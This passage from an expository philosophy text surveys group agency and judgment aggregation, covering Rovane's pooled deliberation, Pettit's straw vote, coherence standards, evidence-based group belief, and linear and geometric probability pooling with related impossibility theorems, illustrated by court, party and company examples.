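Rovane (2014), in *Group Agency and Individualism*, thinks votes cause so much trouble because people who vote the same way on one question often have different reasons, which will lead them to vote differently on the next. She therefore finds it odd to start with methods that add up opinions and then add constraints to stop them from going wrong. She would start from how a person reasons. A person deciding what to do tries to remove contradictions from their beliefs, sort out their priorities, identify their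 options and work out what would be best given everything they think.

Rovane's main example is her own philosophy department at Columbia, which had to decide what to require of its doctoral students. Her colleagues disagreed about foreign languages, logic, the history of philosophy and examinations, while Rovane wanted no standard requirement except the dissertation. Voting on each requirement separately might have produced an incoherent programme. They could have avoided that by voting on complete, coherent programmes, much as Pettit's committee offers members consistent packages. But those who voted for the winning programme might have had different reasons, and the director of graduate studies could only have justified it to students by saying that most of the faculty had voted for it.

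Rovane proposes that members pool their considerations and reason from all of them. She compares this with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. The general in charge wanted to keep the teams of scientists apart for security, but the director, Robert Oppenheimer, insisted that they share their findings. He also told them not to come to meetings with conclusions they meant to defend. In a department that worked like this, Rovane would help weigh every proposed language requirement, even though she would dismiss them all if the decision were hers. The department's reasons would also carry over from one question to another. If it decided that a language requirement was useless without a high level of proficiency, it would have to ask whether the same was true of a logic requirement.

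A group using a straw vote could record its reasons as well as its decisions. If the department put "a language requirement is useless without high proficiency" on its agenda, it could check its later judgments against that too. Rovane considers a vote on programmes, each with a stated rationale. She says that if the rationale really governs later decisions, the group is deliberating and no longer adding up opinions. Her view is then closer to Pettit's than it first appears, since the later form of the straw vote also relies on discussion.

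Pooling may not produce a decision when members agree on all the relevant considerations but weigh them differently. Two professors may accept the same facts but disagree about whether two years of German are worth the time they take from philosophy. If further discussion doesn't bring them to agree, the department must vote, let someone decide or leave the question open. Rovane says that a department that deliberates in her way won't face the discursive dilemma, but this is true only if its deliberations reach a conclusion. She offers her account as a standard for judging whether a group is really an agent, not as a realistic model for very large groups. By that standard, it is doubtful whether a group that uses straw votes without recording any reasons is an agent.

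Rovane's view of the members is more radical. She thinks that when she reasons from the department's pooled considerations, this part of her thinking belongs to the department and literally isn't hers. A person who takes part in group agents is then partly divided between several points of view. Rovane concludes that no agent, not even a single human being, is given by nature, and that each exists only through the effort to reason as one. Szigeti finds it worrying that members should give up their separate viewpoints, and thinks this would let them escape responsibility for what they do. The straw vote doesn't require them to give up their viewpoints, because A can work out what would make the committee's record consistent and still ask, as A, whether to vote for it.

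### What the procedure guarantees

If the members complete the straw-vote procedure successfully, the group's recorded judgments are consistent, but nothing guarantees that they will complete it. The impossibility theorems explain why a second vote can't help by itself. If each member considers only the proposition when voting at step 6, the group is still voting issue by issue. It escapes the theorems only when at least one member lets the group's other recorded judgments affect their vote.

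Szigeti describes a tenure committee that knows its views are inconsistent, runs the whole procedure and fails to resolve the inconsistency because no member will revise anything. He would hold the members responsible for any harm that follows, equally or according to how good their reasons for refusing were. That may be fair, but the university still wouldn't know whether to employ the candidate.

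Members can also reach consistency by keeping the wrong judgments. The shop's managers could make their record consistent by ignoring the count of 25 coats, perhaps because a junior employee did the counting. Feedback, unlike sequential priority, gives them a chance to count again, but they may not take it. Townsend objects more generally that Pettit's idea of self-regulation doesn't adequately account for the first-person point of view from which people make up their minds. For example, a committee might ask only which vote would be easiest to reverse, without reconsidering whether the candidate teaches well.

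A group that must have an answer could combine the straw vote with a fixed rule, used only if two rounds of revision fail. The rule's insensitivity to evidence would then matter only in conflicts that the members couldn't resolve. But the choice of rule would affect how hard they tried to resolve them. If the tenure committee's fallback were to deduce the result from the three criteria, the candidate would get tenure, which all the members oppose, so each would have a reason to compromise first. If the fallback were to refuse tenure, they could all get the result they wanted without agreeing on what was wrong with the candidate.

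## Whether a group must be consistent, or must build on its members' views

A fixed rule and a straw vote both resolve conflicts among the judgments a group gets from its members. But some philosophers think a group can tolerate certain contradictions, so it may not always need to resolve them. Others think a group should base its judgments on its evidence rather than on its members' opinions.

### Beliefs that are each likely but cannot all be true

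Even a person who follows the evidence can end up with inconsistent beliefs. Suppose a lottery sells 1,000 tickets and exactly one will win. It seems reasonable to believe that any particular ticket will lose, since its chance of losing is 99.9 per cent. But someone who believes this about every ticket, and also believes that one will win, has beliefs that cannot all be true. Similarly, an author who has checked every sentence in a long book believes each one, but may sensibly admit in the preface that the book must contain some mistakes.

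Fitelson, in *Round Table on Coherence (Part I)*, takes these cases as a sign that consistency is too strong a requirement for all-or-nothing belief, and looks for a weaker one that still rules out some sets of beliefs. Philosophers who insist on consistency tend to end up with implausible views about what the evidence supports. Others conclude that beliefs don't have to cohere at all.

In *Individual Coherence and Group Coherence*, Briggs, Cariani and colleagues apply a requirement of this kind to groups. They count how many of a group's judgments would be false in each possible situation. The judgments are incoherent if a different set of judgments on the same propositions would have no more false ones in any situation and fewer in at least one.

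The next table applies this test to the three judges who disagreed about a breach of contract and shows how many of the court's three judgments would be false.

| What is true | Contract, breach, not liable | Contract, breach, liable | Contract only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract and breach | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Contract only | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Breach only | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Neither | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

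The majority's judgments, in the first column, are inconsistent, so at least one is false in every row. But every other position makes more mistakes in at least one row, so the majority's judgments are coherent. Of the four inconsistent positions the court could take, only the majority's passes this test. For example, a court that found neither a contract nor a breach, but still held the defendant liable, would make two mistakes in each of the first three rows and one in the last. "Contract only" never makes more mistakes than that, and in the second row it makes fewer.

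Majority judgments are always coherent if every member is consistent and no vote is tied. A consistent member's judgments describe one way the world could be. Suppose that a member picked at random is right about everything. The probability that a proposition is true is then the share of members who accept it. The majority's judgment on each proposition is therefore more likely to be right than wrong, so reversing any of these judgments would raise the expected number of mistakes. An alternative set of judgments that never made more mistakes in any situation could not raise the expected number, so no such alternative exists and the majority's judgments are coherent.

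In the contract case, the majority makes exactly one mistake whichever judge is right. If the court adopted Judge 1's position, it would make no mistakes if Judge 1 were right and two if either of the others were, an average of one and a third.

Briggs and colleagues also prove an impossibility result showing that more complex versions of the paradox can arise even under this weaker standard. One way to produce such a case is to let the members be inconsistent too, which seems fair if the group may be. Suppose five detectives know that exactly two of five suspects committed a burglary. Each detective has narrowed the list to three suspects and thinks each of them equally likely to be guilty. Each of the three then has a two-in-three chance of being guilty, so the detective judges all three guilty and the other two innocent. Like the beliefs about lottery tickets, these judgments are inconsistent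 but coherent.

If every suspect is on three of the five lists, the majority finds all five guilty. Three of those judgments must be false. If the detectives had found everyone innocent, only two judgments would have been false, so the majority's judgments fail even the weaker test.

### What members can act on

The editors of an encyclopedia could adopt the weaker standard without much trouble. They might have good evidence for each of 50,000 entries and still warn readers that some are wrong. Readers usually look up one entry at a time, so they rarely need all the entries to be true together.

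The party that accepts a tax cut and a rise in defence spending, but denies that it will do both, would also pass the test. Its ministers would still write a budget that cannot work. The person with the lottery beliefs avoids this problem by remembering how likely each belief is. They know that 1,000 small doubts add up, so they don't bet heavily that every ticket will lose. The ministers hear only yes or no, so they can't tell which of the party's judgments to trust less.

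The test also measures accuracy, which is a good standard for beliefs but a poor one for intentions. Suppose a party intends to cut taxes, to spend more on defence, and not to do both. Its ministers cannot carry out all three intentions, so it would be a mistake to score the party as right on two out of three.

The economist Robert Sugden has asked whether group agents must be rational at all. Groups suffer when their members' views don't fit together, but that alone doesn't settle the question. Suppose one flatmate pays £60 for a bet that returns £100 if it rains tomorrow, and another pays £60 for a bet that returns £100 if it stays dry. Together they are certain to lose £20, although each may have judged the weather sensibly. Easwaran and Stern, in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, accept that different people are under no general rational pressure to make their degrees of belief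 cohere, even though they do worse together when they don't. They think such pressure exists only in particular cases. Sharing money seems to be one of them. If the flatmates are both betting next month's rent, they have a reason to talk first, and the ministers are always in that position.

Gaus (2012), in *Constructivist and Ecological Modeling of Group Rationality*, objects to List and Pettit's whole approach to design. He calls it constructivist because it treats the discursive dilemma as a primary challenge and generally supports, with qualifications, the premise-based rule as a way to avoid it. He contrasts it with an ecological approach inspired by theorists such as Friedrich Hayek and Gerd Gigerenzer, who judge a way of deciding by how well it works in the setting where people use it. The right standard may then vary between settings. For example, a firm's sales staff might assume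 that demand will rise, so that they keep looking for customers, while its buyers assume that demand will fall, so that they don't buy too much stock. Each assumption helps its department avoid the more expensive mistake, and a single shared forecast might make both departments worse at their jobs.

List and Pettit can tolerate a firm with two contradictory forecasts, because they don't require an agent to be perfectly rational. But the contradiction is more than tolerable, because it is useful as long as the two departments can work separately. When the firm has to decide whether to build a second warehouse, someone must choose a forecast. Pettit's straw vote lets members isolate a contradiction they can't remove, and the ecological view suggests that some groups should do this from the start.

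Kornhauser and Sager also came to doubt that we should always demand a single reasoned view from a group. The friends in their restaurant example did not need one, and the same may be true of groups making more serious decisions. If a parliament banned a pesticide because some members wanted to protect bees and others wanted to protect farm workers, the ban would be just as clear as if they had agreed on the reason. The reasons start to matter when a grower asks for permission to use the pesticide in sealed greenhouses, where it would harm workers but not bees. Officials who are supposed to carry out parliament's purpose would need to know what that purpose was before they could answer.

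### Scientists who share a paper

Scientific co-authors may be better placed than ministers to use majority voting. Bright, Dang and Heesen (2017), in *A Role for Judgment Aggregation in Coauthoring Scientific Papers*, recommend it as a test of what a team should publish. They treat a paper as a public document, which need not state what the team believes. In many teams one or two people write the final text, and in a physics experiment with hundreds of authors nobody can assess every part. Bright and colleagues therefore think it is too much to ask every author to endorse every claim.

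They start from scientific norms that the sociologist Robert Merton described in 1942 and that scientists still supported in later surveys. Scientists should judge a claim regardless of who made it, so each author's vote should count equally. They should also scrutinize every claim, so each proposition should need the same amount of support. Nobody may publish a paper that contradicts itself, or assert premises while leaving out a conclusion that was on the agenda. But no norm requires a team to answer every question, or to publish anything when its members disagree widely.

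Bright and colleagues can therefore give up universal domain, the demand that a procedure work for every possible combination of opinions. Co-authors discuss their results for as long as they like. If a majority vote on each proposition would then give consistent and closed judgments, they publish those judgments, and otherwise they publish nothing. They don't have to vote, as long as each claim in the finished paper has majority support. Bright, Dang and Heesen confirm in a note that each proposition in their own article has the support of at least two of them.

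A team's majority views are guaranteed to be consistent if every set of propositions that cannot all be true contains a pair that no author accepts together. Any two majorities of the same team share at least one member, so if a majority accepted each proposition in the pair, at least one author would accept both. The team therefore can't accept the whole set. The three judges don't meet this condition, because for every pair among the contract, the breach and the denial of liability, one judge accepts both. Teams may also be consistent without meeting the condition, and Bright and colleagues would let them publish too.

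Giving experts the final say on their own subjects would not avoid the problem. Suppose a chemist decides whether a pipe contains lead, an engineer decides whether the pipe is safe, and both agree that a pipe containing lead is unsafe. If the chemist finds lead but the engineer doubts that finding and calls the pipe safe, their paper will contradict itself. Bright and colleagues want experts to use their knowledge in discussion instead, by persuading the others or earning their trust.

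Requiring unanimity would avoid contradictions, and by their reading, a committee of medical journal editors asks for it in its guidance. But they think unanimity is too strict a requirement for large teams. When a team at Fermilab, the American particle physics laboratory, reported signs of unexplained extra particles in 2008, nearly a third of its roughly 600 scientists refused to sign the paper.

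Taking an author's name off a paper can also remove a contradiction. If the three judges were co-authors and Judge 3 withdrew, the other two would agree only that there was a contract. They could publish that finding and say nothing about the rest. A majority of two authors is both of them, so neither can publish a claim over the other's objection. Bright and colleagues apply this to a famous 1979 evolutionary biology paper by Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin. Lewontin later said that Gould had written most of it, including polemical sections that he himself did not completely agree with. By the majority standard, Gould should have published it alone.

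This proposal keeps consistency but gives up the guarantee of an answer. That is workable for a team of researchers, which can decline to publish, and for a medical conference, which can end without agreeing on a statement about the best treatment for a disease. But a hospital that has to treat patients tomorrow needs a policy. Bright and colleagues also require consistency only within each paper. They accept that the claims in many published papers, taken together, may be inconsistent, so science as a whole is in much the same position as the encyclopedia.

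### Starting from the evidence

In *Reasons, Coherence, and Group Rationality*, Hedden questions the assumption behind all these procedures that what a group ought to believe depends on what its members believe. We usually think a person ought to believe what their evidence supports, rather than whatever most of their earlier opinions imply, and Hedden applies the same standard to groups.

Suppose an urn contains black cubes, white cubes, black balls and white balls in equal numbers, and someone draws an object at random. One member of a two-person group learns only that it is black, and the other learns only that it is a cube. Each should think there is a 50 per cent chance that it is a black cube, but if the group has both pieces of evidence, it should be certain. If both members had learned only that the object was black, each should still have thought the chance was 50 per cent, and so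 should the group. A rule that uses only the members' opinions on whether the object is a black cube would give the same answer in both cases.

The example assumes that a group has all the evidence that any of its members has. Hedden also considers counting only the evidence that most members have, or only what they all have. In the urn example, both members know that the object is either black or a cube. Three of the four kinds of object fit that description, so a group limited to this shared evidence should give the black cube a one-in-three chance. It would be less confident than either member.

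Hedden is most sympathetic to a fourth possibility, that a group's evidence also depends on how the group is organised. Suppose a worker at a chemical plant knows that a valve leaks and reports it to an inbox that nobody reads. The company has evidence of the leak if any member's evidence counts, but it may not if organisation matters. The second view fits the company's behaviour, which takes no account of the report. But it also has the awkward implication that a company could make it reasonable to believe its plant is safe by keeping bad news from the people who could act on it. We would want to criticise how that company collects evidence, even if its belief fitted the evidence it had.

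Hedden argues that a group that follows its evidence will be consistent without having to aim for it. The idea comes from the philosopher Niko Kolodny. If the same evidence can't support both a proposition and its negation, anyone who believes both must be going beyond the evidence on at least one.

The argument assumes that all evidence is true. If a group could have false evidence, it might have evidence for p from one source and for not-p from another. The argument also assumes that the evidence supports only one attitude to each proposition. Otherwise, one reasonable way of weighing the evidence might support p while another supported not-p, and a group that used both could contradict itself without believing anything unreasonable. Hedden says that most epistemologists accept the first assumption but that the second is controversial.

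### Votes as evidence

Lara Buchak and Pettit argued in 2015 that Kolodny's idea fails for groups. As Hedden reports, they regard members as the "evidence-channels" between a group and the world. A group learns about the world through its members, as a person does by looking and listening, so a majority vote for p gives the group evidence for p. In the contract case, the court then has evidence that there was a contract, that it was breached, and that the defendant is not liable, so it can follow its evidence on each proposition and still contradict itself.

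Hedden replies that a majority can be wrong, so its beliefs aren't automatically evidence. At most two of the court's three conclusions are true, so at most two can be part of its evidence. Any two of them imply that the third is false, so the evidence can't support all three.

Buchak and Pettit could avoid this reply by treating the votes as the evidence. Two judges voted that there was a contract, whether or not there was one. The facts about who voted for what are all consistent, and the court can ask what they support together.

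Suppose again that each judge is right about each premise 70 per cent of the time, that each premise had an even chance of being true before the vote, and that all of these are independent. Two judges found a contract and one did not. The no cancels one of the yeses, which leaves the equivalent of a single judge's yes, so the contract is 70 per cent likely. By the same reasoning, so is the breach. The chance of both is 49 per cent (0.7 × 0.7). If the judges were right 80 per cent of the time, it would be 64 per cent.

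These figures show why the court should not treat the votes on liability as separate evidence. Judges 2 and 3 worked out their verdicts from the premises, so their votes against liability add no information beyond their votes on the contract and the breach. Counting votes can't settle whether the evidence supports liability, because that depends on how reliable the judges are.

The 70 per cent case also creates a difficulty for Hedden. The contract and the breach are each more likely than not, but it is also slightly more likely than not that the defendant isn't liable. If evidence supports a belief by making it more likely than not, then the court's evidence supports all three judgments, although it contains nothing false. A higher standard would solve the problem here, but the lottery shows that any standard short of certainty will fail somewhere. Fitelson points out in *Round Table on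 Coherence (Part II)* that anyone whose beliefs all fit their evidence will still meet the weaker coherence requirement. Hedden could avoid the difficulty by having the court replace yes-or-no judgments with degrees of belief, which he thinks should also follow a group's evidence.

### Who decides what the evidence supports

Suppose the judges have all read the same file and disagree about what it supports. Hedden thinks there is one correct answer, although what it is may be indeterminate. The court still has to reach a verdict. If the judges vote on whether the file supports each proposition, their majorities may conflict just as before.

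Buchak and Pettit similarly argue that a person who notices an inconsistency in their beliefs learns that at least one of them lacks support, and can look for that belief. When the majority views in a group conflict, however, the members may all have responded properly to different evidence. Even if they all have the same evidence, the group may have no way to tell which majority misread it.

Hedden answers by separating what a group ought to believe from how it should try to find that out. Voting, deferring to experts and discussion are all fallible ways of finding out what the evidence supports, as a thermometer is for temperature. We often have a fairly good idea of what the evidence supports, which is enough to compare procedures, even though it may be hard to know exactly. Hedden adds that no theory of rationality gives guidance that people can always follow, since people are sometimes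 wrong even about what they believe.

This changes how we should judge procedures for producing a voice. A conspiracy theorist may be consistent and yet further from what the evidence supports than someone with sensible beliefs and a few small contradictions. So Hedden doesn't think that sometimes producing contradictions is enough to reject a procedure. A group whose earlier judgments conflict with established physics would do better to accept the physics and tolerate a contradiction until it found the mistake. How often a procedure goes wrong, and how badly, depends on what opinions people actually hold. Hedden notes that researchers have studied this extensively for preferences in elections but much less for beliefs.

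Hedden's view can also help members using Pettit's straw-vote procedure when they must decide which of several conflicting judgments to revise. They can look for the one with the weakest evidence. If they disagree about which one that is, they will still need some way to decide, so an account of what a group ought to believe can guide the common voice but can't replace it.

### Goals that the evidence leaves open

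Hedden's view fits well with a drug regulator that has to judge whether a medicine is safe. The regulator has evidence, its question has a true answer, and its members' opinions matter only so far as they help to find that answer. A party deciding what to want is different, because evidence can show how much a tax cut would cost, but perhaps not whether the party should care more about low taxes or about hospitals.

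Hedden concedes that the view is less plausible for preferences than for beliefs, because it works only if a group's reasons settle which preferences it should have, and almost nobody thinks they do. He gives the view a limited defence by arguing that a person's tastes are among their reasons. People with different tastes in ice cream may reasonably want different flavours, but this doesn't show that two people with exactly the same reasons could reasonably want different things.

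Intentions are harder still. Philosophers have long discussed a donkey that stands between two equally good bales of hay and could reasonably go to either. A group in the same position has a further problem, because its members have to go the same way. If a lifeboat crew could reach a wreck equally well by passing north or south of an island, the helmsman couldn't work out from the evidence which way to steer, and the lookout couldn't work out which side to watch for rocks. If they chose different routes, the boat could run aground even though each choice was reasonable. They need the coxswain to pick a route, even though neither is better.

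## Degrees of belief and strengths of desire

If each judge is right 70 per cent of the time, the votes in the contract case make it 70 per cent likely that there was a contract and 70 per cent likely that there was a breach, but only 49 per cent likely that there were both. A court that answers yes to each and no to both contradicts itself, but a court that announced those probabilities would not. So a group might escape the discursive dilemma if its voice stated how likely things are and how much the group wants them.

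Decision theorists often represent an individual's degrees of belief as probabilities, and how strongly the individual wants each outcome as numbers called utilities. The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. On this view, a rational person chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

### Whether members can state the numbers

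Pettit sets this approach aside because people can't report exact degrees of belief. Someone who expects rain may not know whether they are 71 or 74 per cent sure, and if members can't state the numbers, nobody can combine them.

The numbers people do state may be inconsistent. Easwaran and Stern imagine someone who is 40 per cent confident that NASA will launch a Mars rover and 60 per cent confident that the rover will land, although it can't land without launching. This person would accept $45 for promising to pay $100 if the rover launches, and would pay $55 for a promise of $100 if it lands. That leaves them $10 down, and they can't recover it, because they collect $100 on the second bet only if they also owe $100 on the first. Philosophers call this a Dutch book, a set of bets that a person would accept individually but that together guarantee a loss.

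For many decisions, though, rough numbers are enough. If every member's figure is within five points of their real degree of belief, the average of the figures is within five points of the real average. Members who find even that too precise could give a range. Pettit's objection therefore seems to show only that a group's probabilities will be approximate, not that the group must do without them.

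The objection to expressing attitudes as numbers is stronger for intentions than for beliefs and desires. A party can be 70 per cent confident that a tax cut will pay for itself, but the minister has to know whether to draft the bill. Even if the voice stated probabilities and utilities, it would still have to announce some plain decisions.

### Averaging probabilities

The simplest way to combine probabilities is linear pooling, which averages the members' probabilities for each proposition, giving some members more weight if the group wishes. Suppose each of the three judges gives 70 per cent to the position they accepted in the contract case and 10 per cent to each of the other positions.

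| | Contract and breach | Contract only | Breach only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 70% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Judge 2 | 10% | 70% | 10% | 10% |
| Judge 3 | 10% | 10% | 70% | 10% |
| Average | 30% | 30% | 30% | 10% |

The court now assigns a probability of 60 per cent to the contract, 60 per cent to the breach and 30 per cent to liability. These probabilities are coherent, and linear pooling always gives a coherent result if the members' own probabilities are coherent, even though it settles each proposition separately. Yes-or-no voting on each proposition separately can produce inconsistent judgments.

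The court has to keep using the numbers, however, because accepting whatever is more likely than not would bring the contradiction back.

### Learning from evidence

The group also has to update its beliefs when it learns something, as Pettit requires of any group agent. The standard rule for probabilities is Bayesian updating. Before learning whether E is true, a person has a view of how likely H is if E is true. When they learn that E is true, they adopt that as their probability for H.

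Suppose two directors, Nina and Omar, are waiting for the results of a trial of a new product. Let E be "the trial goes well" and H be "the national launch succeeds". Nina thinks that E is 80 per cent likely and that H would be 90 per cent likely given E. Omar's figures are 20 and 10 per cent.

If the directors pool before updating, the company gives E a probability of 50 per cent. Nina gives 72 per cent to E and H both being true (0.8 × 0.9) and Omar gives 2 per cent (0.2 × 0.1), so the company gives 37 per cent. Its probability for H given E is then 74 per cent (0.37 ÷ 0.5). But if the trial goes well and both directors update before pooling, Nina gives H 90 per cent, Omar gives it 10 per cent, and the company gives it 50 per cent.

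If the company launches only when success is at least 60 per cent likely, its decision depends on when the directors state their opinions. In *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, Dietrich (2021) warns that people may be able to manipulate such a group by delaying information, and that the group can't carry out stable plans.

The two answers differ because they give the directors different weights. When the company updates the pooled figures, Nina's opinion about the launch counts four times as much as Omar's, because she thought the good result four times as likely as he did, and 0.8 × 90 plus 0.2 × 10 is 74. Averaging again gives them equal weight. The company could record who had expected what and change the weights to match, but then its beliefs would depend on the directors' past opinions as well as their present ones.

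*Groupthink* (Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak 2014) shows how a group can lose money in this way. In its example, Acme's board has two equal blocs. One thinks a planned anvil factory has a two-in-three chance of success and a balloon factory a one-in-three chance. The other bloc thinks the reverse. Both think one factory's success has no bearing on the other's.

A stockbroker offers the board a bet that costs $20,000 and returns $37,000 if exactly one factory succeeds. Both blocs put the chance of this at five in nine, which makes the bet worth about $20,560, so the board accepts. The anvil factory then fails. The broker offers a second bet, which costs $18,000 and returns $37,000 if the balloon factory also fails. The blocs' average probability for this is one half, so the board values the bet at $18,500 and accepts again. Exactly one of the two bets will pay, so the board has spent $38,000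 to get back $37,000. If the anvil factory had succeeded, the broker would have offered a bet on the balloon factory's success, with the same result.

The broker could not have trapped any single member this way. Each bloc would have taken the second bet after one result for the anvil factory and refused it after the other, so neither bloc was certain to lose. The board would have refused that bet after either result if it had updated its original averages, which put the chance of the bet paying at only four in nine.

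Changing the weights in advance doesn't help unless one member gets all the weight. Russell and colleagues use earlier results to show that one member must be a dictator if the group updates correctly and sets its probability for each proposition using only members' probabilities for that proposition. Issue-by-issue methods therefore fail for probabilities too, although the failure appears only when the group learns something.

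### Geometric pooling and its costs

Geometric pooling gives a group probability to each possibility, where a possibility settles every question the group is considering. For each possibility, the group multiplies its n members' probabilities and takes the nth root, which is the square root for a group of two. It then scales the results so that they add up to 100 per cent.

| | E and H | E but not H | Not E |
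|---|---|---|---|
| Nina | 72% | 8% | 20% |
| Omar | 2% | 18% | 80% |
| Linear pool | 37% | 13% | 50% |
| Geometric pool | 18.75% | 18.75% | 62.5% |

The geometric pool makes H 50 per cent likely given E, whether the directors pool before or after learning E. The order makes no difference because learning E removes the possibilities in which E is false but leaves the ratios between the others unchanged. In a geometric pool, the ratio between two possibilities depends only on the ratios that the members assign to that pair. Given E, Nina thinks H nine times as likely as not-H, and Omar thinks not-H nine times as likely as H, so their ratios cancel out however likely each of them thought E was.

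This also works when only one member learns something. If Nina learns E and Omar doesn't, her probability for not-E falls to zero. Zero multiplied by anything is zero, so the company also rules out not-E and again gives H a probability of 50 per cent. This is useful for a group whose members specialise, but it also means that a member who is wrongly certain of something can make the whole group certain of it. If the members between them rule out every possibility, the method gives no answer.

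A more surprising drawback is that a group may have to reject a probability that all its members agree on. Suppose two engineers know that a machine has failed because of its pump, valve or cable.

| | Pump | Valve | Cable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer 1 | 1/7 | 4/7 | 2/7 |
| Engineer 2 | 4/7 | 1/7 | 2/7 |

If the group respects the engineers' agreement about the cable, it gives the cable a probability of 2/7. If it also treats the engineers alike and the three causes alike, it must give the pump and the valve 5/14 each. The engineers then find that the pump works, so the group updates to 5/9 for the valve and 4/9 for the cable. But Engineer 1 now gives the valve 2/3 and the cable 1/3, while Engineer 2 gives them 1/3 and 2/3. Since their opinions mirror each other, the group should give each remaining cause 1/2.

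Russell and colleagues use this pattern to prove that no rule can update correctly, treat members alike, treat possibilities alike and always respect unanimous probabilities. In groups of two, the other three requirements conflict even if the rule may treat possibilities differently. Geometric pooling violates the unanimity requirement. It initially gives each cause a probability of one third, although both engineers think the cable is less likely than that. It also protects Acme's board by setting the probability that exactly one factory succeeds at one half, so the board refuses the first bet even though every member wants to take it.

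Pooling can make every member more satisfied even when it changes a probability they all share. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, model a neural network as a group of smaller agents whose probabilities also express what they want to happen. They measure an agent's satisfaction with an outcome by the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. Suppose two agents each give 90 per cent to A, but one gives 7 per cent to B and 3 per cent to C, while the other gives 3 per cent to B and 7 per cent to C. Their geometric pool gives A about 91 per cent, and each agent's expected satisfaction is slightly higher under the pool than under its own probabilities. Lee and colleagues prove that a linear pool can never make one agent better off without making another worse off, and that the same is true of a geometric pool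 of two different agents when there are only two outcomes.

The result of geometric pooling also depends on how the group divides up the possibilities. If Acme's board considers only whether exactly one factory will succeed, geometric pooling gives this a probability of 5/9, and the board takes the bet. If the board considers the four combinations of success and failure, the probability is 1/2. Linear pooling gives 5/9 in both cases.

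Russell and colleagues also consider fixing the group's starting probabilities and updating them only on what members are certain of. This handles new evidence correctly and resembles Hedden's idea that a group should follow its evidence. But if every member moved from 10 to 90 per cent confidence in something, the group's probability wouldn't change.

### Combining desires

A group can contradict itself about what it wants even when its members agree about the facts. Suppose a party has money for a tax cut, more defence spending or more hospital spending, and its three leaders rank these options as follows.

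| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader A | tax cut | defence | hospitals |
| Leader B | defence | hospitals | tax cut |
| Leader C | hospitals | tax cut | defence |

A and C prefer the tax cut to defence, A and B prefer defence to hospitals, and B and C prefer hospitals to the tax cut, so the majority's preferences are cyclic. If the party started with the hospital plan, it would pay a little to switch to defence, a little more to switch to the tax cut, and more again to return to hospitals.

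Rankings don't show how much more a person wants one thing than another. To measure this, we can give each leader's favourite option a utility of 10 and their least favourite a utility of 0. A's utility for defence is 9 if A would be just as happy with defence for certain as with a gamble that gives a 90 per cent chance of the tax cut and a 10 per cent chance of hospitals.

| | Tax cut | Defence | Hospitals |
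|---|---|---|---|
| Leader A | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Leader B | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Leader C | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 14 | 19 | 12 |

Totals can't form a cycle, so the party can now choose defence. But the units are arbitrary. Doubling all of C's numbers would leave C's preferences the same but raise the totals to 18 for the tax cut and 22 for hospitals, and hospitals would win. So someone has to decide how one leader's units compare with another's.

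In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, plus a constant, if two conditions hold. First, the group and all its members are rational in the sense that they rank lotteries by expected utility. Lotteries are options whose outcomes have known probabilities. Second, the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are.

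The condition about indifference means that the group's utility can depend only on the members' utilities, since it can't change unless at least one of theirs does. For the group and for each member, a fair coin toss between two outcomes has an expected utility halfway between those of the outcomes. With unequal chances, it is the average weighted by those chances. The group's utility must therefore be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and Dietrich notes that they could even be negative, unless the group must also agree with its members when they all prefer the same option.

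Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) point out in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* that Harsanyi assumed everyone agrees on the probabilities. Much political disagreement doesn't fit this assumption, because people who all want peace and prosperity may have very different ideas about how to get them.

### When beliefs and desires both differ

Suppose two partners own a café. One wants to turn it into a restaurant and the other into a bar. They could pay for a survey of their customers and do whatever it recommends. Each partner values their own plan at 1, the other's plan at −1 and leaving the café as it is at 0. The survey costs each of them 0.1.

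The first partner is 90 per cent sure that the survey will favour a restaurant, and the second thinks the chance is only 10 per cent. Each therefore expects 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.7 from the plan, and both want to go ahead. But if the café averages their utilities, either result is worth 0 before the cost and −0.1 after it, so the café should refuse the survey whatever it thinks the customers will say.

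Even a small disagreement can produce this conflict. If the partners put the chance of a restaurant at 51 and 49 per cent, and the survey lowered each partner's utility by 0.01, each would expect to gain 0.01 from a plan that the café valued at −0.01. If the café gave one partner's utilities more weight, a suitable change in the stakes would produce the same conflict.

In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) proved a general version of this. They assumed that a group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs and its values only on its members' values. They also assumed that the group adopts any belief all its members share, and never chooses an option when every member considers another better. Only a dictatorial way of combining beliefs satisfies all four conditions.

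That result concerns a procedure that has to work for many combinations of opinions, but Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, found that the difficulty arises even for a single combination. If the members' beliefs and values are sufficiently independent, a group that maximises expected utility and respects its members' shared preferences must take its preferences from a single member, a dictator. A stronger condition also requires the group to prefer an option whenever some members prefer it and the rest are indifferent. An indifferent dictator then has to give way to the others, so no solution remains unless, as Mongin says in a later article, the members have identical probabilities or identical utilities.

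Replacing exact probabilities with ranges helps only if members' ranges overlap. Suppose each partner prefers the survey only if it is better at every probability in their range. If the first partner puts the chance of a restaurant between 40 and 90 per cent and the second puts it between 10 and 60, neither prefers the survey, so the café can refuse it without overruling anyone. The café can use the range they share, 40 to 60 per cent, but it will have no preference in many other cases. If their ranges are 60 to 90 and 10 to 40, both prefer the survey and the conflict returns.

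Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, considers members who think some probabilities more plausible than others. He proves that, even if their opinions are very similar, the group must ignore somebody unless there is a probability that they all find most plausible.

Even members with the same range can agree for opposite reasons. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* shows this with a 2025 example of two politicians who share a range of 20 to 80 per cent. If the café partners shared that range, neither could rule out gaining from the survey, since one would gain at 80 per cent and the other at 20. Yet the café would lose at every probability between 20 and 80 per cent.

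### Which agreements a group should respect

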